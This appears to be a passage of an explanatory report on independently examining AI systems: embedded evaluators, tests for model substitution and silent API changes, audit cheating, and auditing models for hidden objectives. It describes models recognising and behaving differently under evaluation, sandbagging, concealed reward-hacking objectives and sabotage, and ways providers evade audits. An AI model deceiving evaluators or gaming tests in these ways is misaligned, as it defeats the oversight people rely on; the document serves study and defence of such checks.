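- Evaluators are independent of the company, have no other significant business with it and keep full editorial control.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
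- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to make redactions, which may only protect specific interests, such as privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators, whose funding continues even if their findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

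Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they get information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect both sides, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. On the last question, they want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and they want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board. If that fails too, they think the worst cases should eventually go to a government body.

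Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR's team would have employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The table compares these terms with those at OpenAI and in the GovAI proposal.

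| | GovAI proposal | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what they can do, and model alignment | Seven questions about one incident | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up the company's own research |
| Duration | Continuous | Six days over three visits | Ongoing |
| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar work | Data and staff on request, but not the company's infrastructure | Employee-like, with company equipment |
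| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | One report; OpenAI could remove non-public information except the general scope and terms | METR publishes; Anthropic can remove non-public information but can't veto conclusions |
| Payment | Terms that protect independence | None, apart from free API credits | METR's standard policy is to take none |

Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward choice by the Forum's stricter standard because it appears to have significant other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

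### Dependence, redaction and evidence

SE Gyges's blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them.

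METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, but it depends on them for access, and it has admitted that concern for future cooperation affected some decisions about the OpenAI report. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

The first results from Anthropic partly support both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator under the company's control would probably not have published that second conclusion, though a finding that threatened to stop a product launch would test METR's independence more.

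Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

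This is much better than redacting material without saying so, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful in those cases. The Forum's conditions call for a time limit on the redaction process, but don't require companies to restore the removed material later. Such a requirement would suit these secrets, since information that could help a competitor this year may be common knowledge in two years.

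Even full publication would not make every finding sound. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title. An evaluator may spend months in a company's office, attend every meeting and learn little more than that the staff seem careful. To turn access into evidence, the evaluator has to define failure, choose cases without the company's help and count the results. METR did this at OpenAI when it traced 100 random messages. It could not do so with many of the stories its reading agents selected, because nobody had time to read the transcripts closely enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

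Repeating an examination is especially difficult when the evidence has to stay inside the company. The company could still let two organisations study the same question separately, using the same records, and have each commit to its conclusion before seeing the other's. If the conclusions differed, outsiders would know that the answer depended on who had done the examination, even without seeing the evidence.

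## Whether the system tested is the system in use

Anyone who relies on a test infers that the system behaves in use as it did under test. That inference can be wrong even if the examiner did everything right. The provider may serve customers a different model, or may have changed the system since the test. The operator may treat the examiner differently from other people. The model may respond to signs that it is being tested.

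The best-known failure of this kind involved Volkswagen, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused in September 2015 of cheating on emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from signs including the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. These signs were reliable because the official test procedure was always the same.

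The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the cars emitted more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess by fitting equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A week after the accusation, the EPA told carmakers it would add tests to look for such software (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015).

### Comparing two sets of outputs

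A company that rents out someone else's model can save money by serving a cheaper model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Customers can't detect this by comparing single answers, because language models pick words partly at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services with their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly, even with the randomness turned off. The researchers think this was probably due to differences in hardware and software.

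Examiners therefore compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected one set of answers from an API and another from a trusted copy of the model. They scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same text, and calculated

D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

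Suppose every answer is a single word. The real model answers "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, while a substitute gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the real model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability is 0.5 for two answers from the substitute, and also for one answer from each model. D is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both sets of answers came from the same model, D would differ from zero only by chance.

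To find out how large D could be by chance, the examiner shuffles all the answers into two new sets, recalculates D and repeats this about a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the examiner concludes that the two sources differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of simulations. The alterations included quantisation and watermarks (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this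 and states that the company did not know about the research before publication.

Later tests need less text. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by asking it to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and a reseller's model picks it in 20 of 50. A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if both models picked 7 equally often, gives 7.9. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries.

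Miao and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of five such questions and compared them with 5,000 answers stored earlier from a trusted source. They tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were right, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

Unofficial resellers seem to commonly substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the services, using a method that identifies a model from its answers to diagnostic questions. Eleven did not match the model advertised. Two of the resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged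 3% of honest services, so one would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 24.

The effects were sometimes large. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. In one test with harmful requests, the official version had a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A safety researcher who had used a reseller would have underestimated the risk from the real model.

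### When outputs cannot tell

A difference in outputs doesn't prove that someone swapped the model. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its settings, for example by adding an instruction to answer in lower case. After such changes, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. A customer would still want to know about the change, but an accusation of fraud would be wrong.

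A match is weak evidence too if the substitute is similar enough. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. A provider can also mix models. When a quantised copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* detected it about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

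Testers can better estimate how often a provider substitutes another model's answers if they collect more answers to each question. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the typical error in the estimated share of substituted answers was at most about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and less than two with 500. But this assumes that the provider mixes models at random. A provider could easily recognise five unusual questions, each repeated 50 times, and send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

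*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question to the API only once and uses questions like those of ordinary users. The examiner generates many answers to the same question with a trusted copy of the model, uses the copy to rank them by how predictable their wording is, and notes where the API's answer would fall. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many questions about a tenth of its answers should land in each tenth. If they cluster at one end, the models differ.

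According to *DiFR* (2025), an examiner can check a particular answer if the provider shares the seed behind its random choices. Otherwise, the examiner can check only whether the answers as a whole follow the right pattern.

Both methods require a copy of the model, so they work only if the weights are public or the developer provides them. For a closed model, the examiner has to use the developer's API as the reference. Comparing a reseller's service with that API can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that gives everyone something other than what it advertises.

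### Changes after the test

A provider that served the right model during a test may replace it the next week. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour, for more than four months in all, and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. The probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so they looked for jumps far outside the normal range.

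The researchers found 37 suspected changes. None affected OpenAI's 19 services, while Fireworks' 14 services averaged about two each per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

On average, each service changed 0.86 times a year. If changes come at random, a service has a 35% chance of changing at least once in the six months after a test. A published finding may therefore be out of date before a regulator acts on it.

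Watching one service this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost equally probable. With the randomness turned off, tiny variations in the computation determine which word the model returns, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. Even slight retraining usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same word every time.

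The examiner can collect three answers to each of five such prompts. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model will give three identical answers for every prompt only about once in a thousand tries. A model whose ties have all broken will give identical answers for every prompt each time.

The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who hadn't read the log could have kept citing test results for a model that no longer handled their requests.

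Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the original test. Changes are not always deliberate. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded responses to up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. The same year, the version of Grok on X ran with improperly altered instructions on three occasions, though nobody had replaced the model.

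### Answers altered for the examiner

In the cases so far, the provider has treated the examiner like any other customer. Regulators often test through a special interface, which makes it easy for a dishonest company to treat them differently. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who has only that interface can't detect a company that cheats carefully.

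Suppose the company knows the questions and how the auditor will measure fairness. If its real model passes, it returns that model's answers. If not, it returns answers from another model that does pass. Everything the auditor sees is consistent with a fair company, and asking more questions only produces more answers from the second model. The auditor can correctly conclude that the interface gives fair answers even though the service may be unfair.

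The proof doesn't apply if the auditor has a second source of information, such as some answers that the auditor can check independently. Godinot and colleagues show that the chance of catching a cheating company then depends on how many answers it altered and how many the auditor can check.

| Answers altered | Answers the auditor can check | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% |
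| 20 | 20 | 65% |
| 2 | 200 | 75% |

A company that needs to hide only a small gap is therefore the hardest to catch. Godinot and colleagues also prove that the company has to alter fewer answers when the smallest group in the audit is smaller. In a group of 20 people, one altered answer moves the approval rate by five percentage points. An auditor can make cheating harder by including more people from small groups, even if those groups are rare among real applicants.

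Auditors may also know roughly what honest answers should look like, for example from their own records of who repaid similar loans. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) works out when such knowledge protects an audit and how to set the threshold for suspicion. The knowledge helps most if the company doesn't have it, because a company with the same records could choose false answers that agree with them.

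In its survey of the field, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* describes another defence, in which the auditor hides the real questions among many others. The auditor can do this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The company supplies answers for a large set of possible applicants, and the auditor secretly retrieves only some of them. The company can't tell which answers to alter, so it would have to falsify far more of them and risk being caught.

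All these defences assume that the auditor is honest. If the auditor colludes with the company, they can insert false answers after the model has run. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that a cryptographic proof of the fairness calculation would not reveal this, because the proof covers the arithmetic but not the source of the numbers.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, unlike the Volkswagen software, which people wrote to recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models can do this. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which.

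The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored best, so models released since may well score higher.

These scores measure an ability the researchers asked the models to use. They don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. A model's written reasoning is a partial guide. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report its developer published with the model), in which the rate of stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts.

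Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. In another study it cites, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The paper also reports, citing Anthropic, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

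A calculation shows why an evaluator might decline. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave badly in use, and has a test that catches 90% of bad models and never fails a good one. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1%. Now suppose a bad model would recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well. The test would catch only 18% of bad models. A clean result would lower the estimate from 10% to just over 8%, so the examiner would learn very little, however many questions the test contained.

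A bad test result is usually more informative than a good one, but it can also mislead. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has inferred that its actions there have no real consequences.

Before relying on a test, examiners can measure how easily models recognise it as a test, which is one purpose of *EvalDetectBench*. They can also write tests that look more like ordinary use. With access to a model's internals, they can suppress the activations that indicate it recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the original clean result was not a good guide to how the model behaves in use.

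### Safeguards

No single safeguard covers all four failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and archived versions | Change since the test | Whether customers get the archived version |
| Signed statements of which model ran | Substitution and change | Whether the same model behaves differently under test |
| Unannounced queries through ordinary accounts | Special treatment of the examiner | Whether the model recognises the questions as a test |
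| Comparison with usage logs | Special treatment and recognition of tests | Whether the logs are complete and genuine |

A fixed version has to include the operator's instructions and filters as well as the weights, or it would not cover changes like those to Grok. If the provider won't keep old versions running, the examiner can at least publish a few hundred answers that the system gave to fixed questions on the day of the test. Anyone could later send the same questions and use the methods above to check whether the service still gives similar answers.

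A provider's signature on a statement establishes who is responsible if the statement is false, but it doesn't show that the statement is true. Secure hardware can supply stronger evidence, and Cai and colleagues found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. The statements also have to cover ordinary customers' requests, because a company that signs only its answers to the examiner has given no evidence about the answers other people get.

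Unannounced queries work best alongside an official test. The examiner sends the same questions through the official interface and through accounts the company can't link to the examiner, then compares the answers. A few hundred answers from each would reveal a large difference. The comparison would also reveal an innocent mismatch, such as the missing consumer safeguards that Anthropic suggested might explain Claude's errors about voting. It would miss a few altered answers among hundreds.

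Usage logs are the most direct check, because they record what the system did when nobody was testing it. Suppose a chatbot gave harmful advice in 2% of 1,000 test conversations and 6% of 1,000 randomly chosen real ones. The margin of error on the difference is below two percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But real users may have asked harder questions. To rule that out, the examiner can run the logged requests through the test setup and score the new answers and the logged ones by the same rules.

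The operator keeps the logs and could remove embarrassing conversations before handing them over. Volunteers who have saved their own conversations can help outsiders detect this by providing copies to check against the logs. Checking a few hundred would probably expose an operator that had deleted 1% of all conversations at random. An operator that deleted only harmful conversations would be easier to catch if the volunteers included people who had complained.

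## How examinability differs from interpretability

Examinability is an outsider's ability to find out what a system does, while interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Checks such as repeating old questions or comparing test results with usage logs depend on examinability, and an examiner can do them without understanding the model at all.

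People use "black box" both for a model that is too complicated to follow and for one whose owner keeps it secret, so the phrase hides the difference between interpretability and examinability. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) names both complexity and secrecy as causes of opacity. Either property can change without the other. If a bank closes its API to outsiders, its system becomes less examinable, but the bank's engineers understand the model as well as before. A better method for reading neural networks improves interpretability, but outsiders who can't get the weights can't apply it.

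### Four cases

| System | Can people who have the model understand how it works? | Can outsiders find out what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| A published scorecard, open to queries | Yes | Yes |
| A simple decision tree, kept secret | Yes | No |
| A large neural network, open to unlimited tests | Only in part | Yes, for many questions |
| A large neural network, kept secret | Only in part | No |

Suppose a lender publishes a scorecard that gives 40 points for a clean payment record, 30 for low debts and 30 for two years in the same job, and says it lends to anyone with 60 or more. Applicants can work out by hand what the decision should be. Queries are still useful, because the lender may not follow its own scorecard. If it refuses an invented applicant with a clean record and low debts, who should have 70 points, it is using some other rule.

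A second lender uses a decision tree with three yes-or-no questions. The tree is simple enough for any clerk to draw, but the lender shows it to nobody and answers no test applications, so a refused applicant learns nothing from its simplicity. If the lender did answer test applications and the examiner knew the three questions, eight applications would cover every possible combination of answers.

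An examiner would need far more tests for a large network than for a simple model. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, so the examiner has to test a sample. But a large enough sample can show whether the network refuses applicants from one group more often than those from another, even if nobody can say what its weights mean. A simple model is therefore easier to examine, but the examiner needs permission to test either kind.

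People affected by a system that is both secret and complicated are in the worst position. Busuioc and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and how it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Some wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". An interpretable model would have helped the officials, but the families would also have needed access to it or to its records.

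### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that the people who control a system are responsible for much of its opacity. They built or bought it for a purpose and judged it good enough, so they must have had reasons. Outsiders can scrutinise those reasons even if they can't follow the model's calculations, by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and how anyone knows that the system meets its goals.

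Kroll distinguishes "intensional" understanding of a system, which comes from its goals and design, from "extensional" understanding, which comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and results. Kroll recommends both, because outsiders often can't get the design documents and designers can't foresee everything a system will do once people use it.

Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, yet companies measure clicks closely enough to know that their systems make money. In Kroll's view, they could also have designed the systems to explain individual choices. Kroll likewise says that engineers could have designed systems with irreproducible results to be reproducible. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can make even a program that uses random numbers repeat its actions exactly.

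This argument is convincing for the lender with the secret tree, which could publish the tree tomorrow, but less convincing for large language models. A bank can decide whether a credit model is fit for judging loans, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't judge in advance whether it is fit for every task customers will give it. Kroll's reply is that people who deploy technology without understanding it well enough commit malpractice, and should not excuse themselves by calling it unknowable. That may settle who is to blame, but an examiner still has to investigate a model that its own developer understands poorly.

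### Explanations from the company under examination

Laws and ethical guidelines often call for companies to explain automated decisions. For complicated models, a company can use a second algorithm to explain a decision after it is made. Some of these algorithms estimate how much each fact about a person contributed to the decision. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For instance, a bank might tell a refused applicant that an extra 10,000 euros of income would have been enough.

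Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an outside examiner has no use for such explanations. They accept that explanations can help when everyone wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. Their argument concerns situations in which interests conflict, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination. It runs as follows:

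1. The company under examination controls the explanations it gives.
2. To check an explanation, the examiner has to query the system.
3. An examiner who can query the system can test it for the fault directly.
4. The explanations are therefore redundant.

Companies have a great deal of control over how their models are explained, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation algorithms to the same model, data and person, and got four markedly different accounts of which facts had mattered. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual, so a bank could choose the least embarrassing one without saying anything false.

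Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a set of diabetes records, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, which it predicted with 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. The two classifiers' explanations were hard to tell apart.

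Even the three-number credit formula from the start leaves room for choice. The widely used method SHAP compares a person with a reference group. For a formula like the bank's, it multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant and the group's average. Take the applicant with one missed payment and a debt share of 50%:

| Reference group | Average missed payments | Average debt share | Contribution of missed payment | Contribution of debt |
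|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.2 | 40% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 |
| Applicants with patchy records | 0.9 | 30% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 |

If the bank compares the applicant with all applicants, the missed payment accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in score. If it compares the applicant with people who have patchy records, debt accounts for more than four-fifths. Both calculations are correct, so the bank can change which factor looks most important by choosing the comparison group. Someone would need the formula, not just the explanation, to see how that choice affects the result.

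A regulator can limit this freedom by prescribing the method and the reference group. The company also loses control over the explanations if examiners produce them with their own tools and access to the model. Bordt and colleagues' argument concerns the company's explanations of single decisions, so it doesn't count against interpretability research in general.

Checking an explanation usually requires querying the system. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that a debt share of 40% would have been low enough, an examiner can submit the same application with that figure. Sometimes people can catch a false explanation without a query. Two applicants with otherwise identical files might compare letters and discover that the bank refused one at a debt share of 38% after telling the other that 40% would be low enough. Records of past decisions allow the same check on a larger scale, but both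 methods work only if suitable cases exist. Even with the source code and training data, an examiner can confirm that the bank ran its explanation algorithm properly but not that it chose the one correct explanation.

How far queries can replace explanations depends on the fault. To look for discrimination, an examiner can submit applications from different groups and compare the results, which is much more direct than reading explanations from the party being examined. But queries can miss a hidden trigger phrase, because the examiner may never type it. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that queries can reveal every legally relevant fault, and they leave open what queries can establish.

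The conclusion therefore holds for faults that an examiner can describe in advance and look for in the outputs. It is too strong for other faults, but a company's explanation is unlikely to help find those either, because a bank that knows about an embarrassing rule has no reason to choose an explanation that reveals it.

### People who need reasons

An examiner who can run a thousand test applications through a bank's system may be able to ignore explanations. A person the bank has refused usually can't run those tests, and wants to know whether to correct an error, pay off a debt or complain.

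American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before banks used machine learning. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The reasons must be specific, accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and include every principal factor. The rules suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender may give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. A lender that uses this method can't pick a comparison group that suits it, but the rules also accept other methods.

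In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rules, said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. It added that explanations based on an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough. The Bureau had been more relaxed under the previous administration, emphasising the rules' flexibility.

Requiring reasons may also improve a system before anyone examines it. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who said developers have to ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. Other analysts doubt the notices give consumers much they can act on.

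These are good arguments for giving people reasons, but they don't make an examiner unnecessary. The law requires accurate reasons, and applicants can rarely check whether the ones they get are accurate. Reasons for individual decisions can also hide a pattern. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a thousand people that it refused them for gaps in employment. None of the letters would show that most of the recipients had taken time off to care for children. Kroll similarly objects that an individual right to explanation sidesteps questions about fairness between groups.

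The cause of a failure also matters, both for assigning blame and for repairing the system. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer is more to blame for having ignored a warning than for missing a fault nobody could have foreseen. An email containing the warning would be better evidence of this than any analysis of the network, so an examiner would need documents and interviews. Interpretability is more useful for finding which part of the model to change, which the developer usually has to do.

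Examiners can't try every input, but understanding what a model has learned could also help them decide where to look for faults. The company's explanations are a poor guide, for the reasons Bordt and colleagues give, but examiners with access to the model can use their own tools. Researchers have tested how much those tools help by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it.

### The search for a hidden objective

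Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. The model tried to earn high scores from its training process, whether or not its answers were good. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective.

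The contest showed that people can uncover a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and none could repeat the contest once they knew the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic addressed this problem by having AI agents play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early guesses. When software ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

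If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 43% of the time with four attempts and 75% of the time with ten. Unless each group had only about four agents, some groups must have found the answer and then failed to recognise it among the wrong guesses.

Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were key to winning. In one successful run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

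Interpretability is only one of the ways to examine a model. Someone who searches training documents needs the developer's permission but doesn't have to understand the network. The search also uses a different kind of access from the one Bordt and colleagues had in mind, since it reveals what the developer taught the model, not how the model reached an answer.

The replay has its own weaknesses. The researchers developed and tested their agents on this same game, so the agents might do worse on a new one. The agents also lost track during long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are imperfect stand-ins for human auditors.

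### Comparisons with plain questioning

Later experiments set interpretability tools directly against cleverer ways of asking questions. The results depend on how the researchers trained the models.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, researchers trained models to keep a word, a coded instruction or the user's gender secret. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Letting the model write the user's next message worked on the same principle. These methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Tools that read activations also helped, but less.

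A model can refuse a question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no sign of it. Nearly every method failed to extract the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The success rate rose when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

An earlier draft of the same paper reported better results for interpretability tools on the secret word. The researchers later realised that the narrow training data had biased the model's activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read. They mixed in unrelated conversations to correct this. Other studies with planted secrets may have the same problem, since researchers usually plant a secret with brief, narrow training.

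Questioning a model can also fail. In the sandbagging contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, the team that prepared the models trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. Taylor and colleagues found that neither reading transcripts nor trying different prompts exposed the sandbaggers. Having the model write the user's messages, which had worked well on the secrets, also failed. Probes did better but raised false alarms. After the contest, the researchers tried several more interpretability methods. Some looked promising, but the researchers found no strong evidence that any would have changed the result.

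In AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the best questioning tool beat every interpretability tool on average. Interpretability tools still helped a lot in some cases. One group of models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which an agent that could only chat found in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, the agent found it in 8. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. Another interpretability tool raised the figure to 14. But two questioning tools, which sent many varied openings for the model to continue, each reached 15.

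No interpretability tool helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Having the model write messages from imaginary users did help, because it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over ordinary chat.

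An openly hostile model is much easier to detect. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse the other two. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result is little evidence of whether the methods would catch a model that does.

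All these experiments used planted behaviours. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose without planting. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers, then changed the prompt to find the cause. The researchers collected 30 answers to each version of the prompt. In one case, a model made a coding mistake because a function's parameters had misleading names, and the obvious test was to rename them. Suppose the mistake appeared in 24 of 30 answers with the original names and 6 of 30 with new ones. The difference would be 60 points, with a margin of error of about 20, so the names would clearly matter. An examiner can find this kind of cause through queries alone.

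Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools that had each helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after tests with two models under study, three families of predicting models and many attempts to make the tools more useful.

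The tools' output usually included both the behaviour and the suspected cause, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never a statement that one had led to the other. Predictors had to guess at the connection, and the output misled them about as often as it helped.

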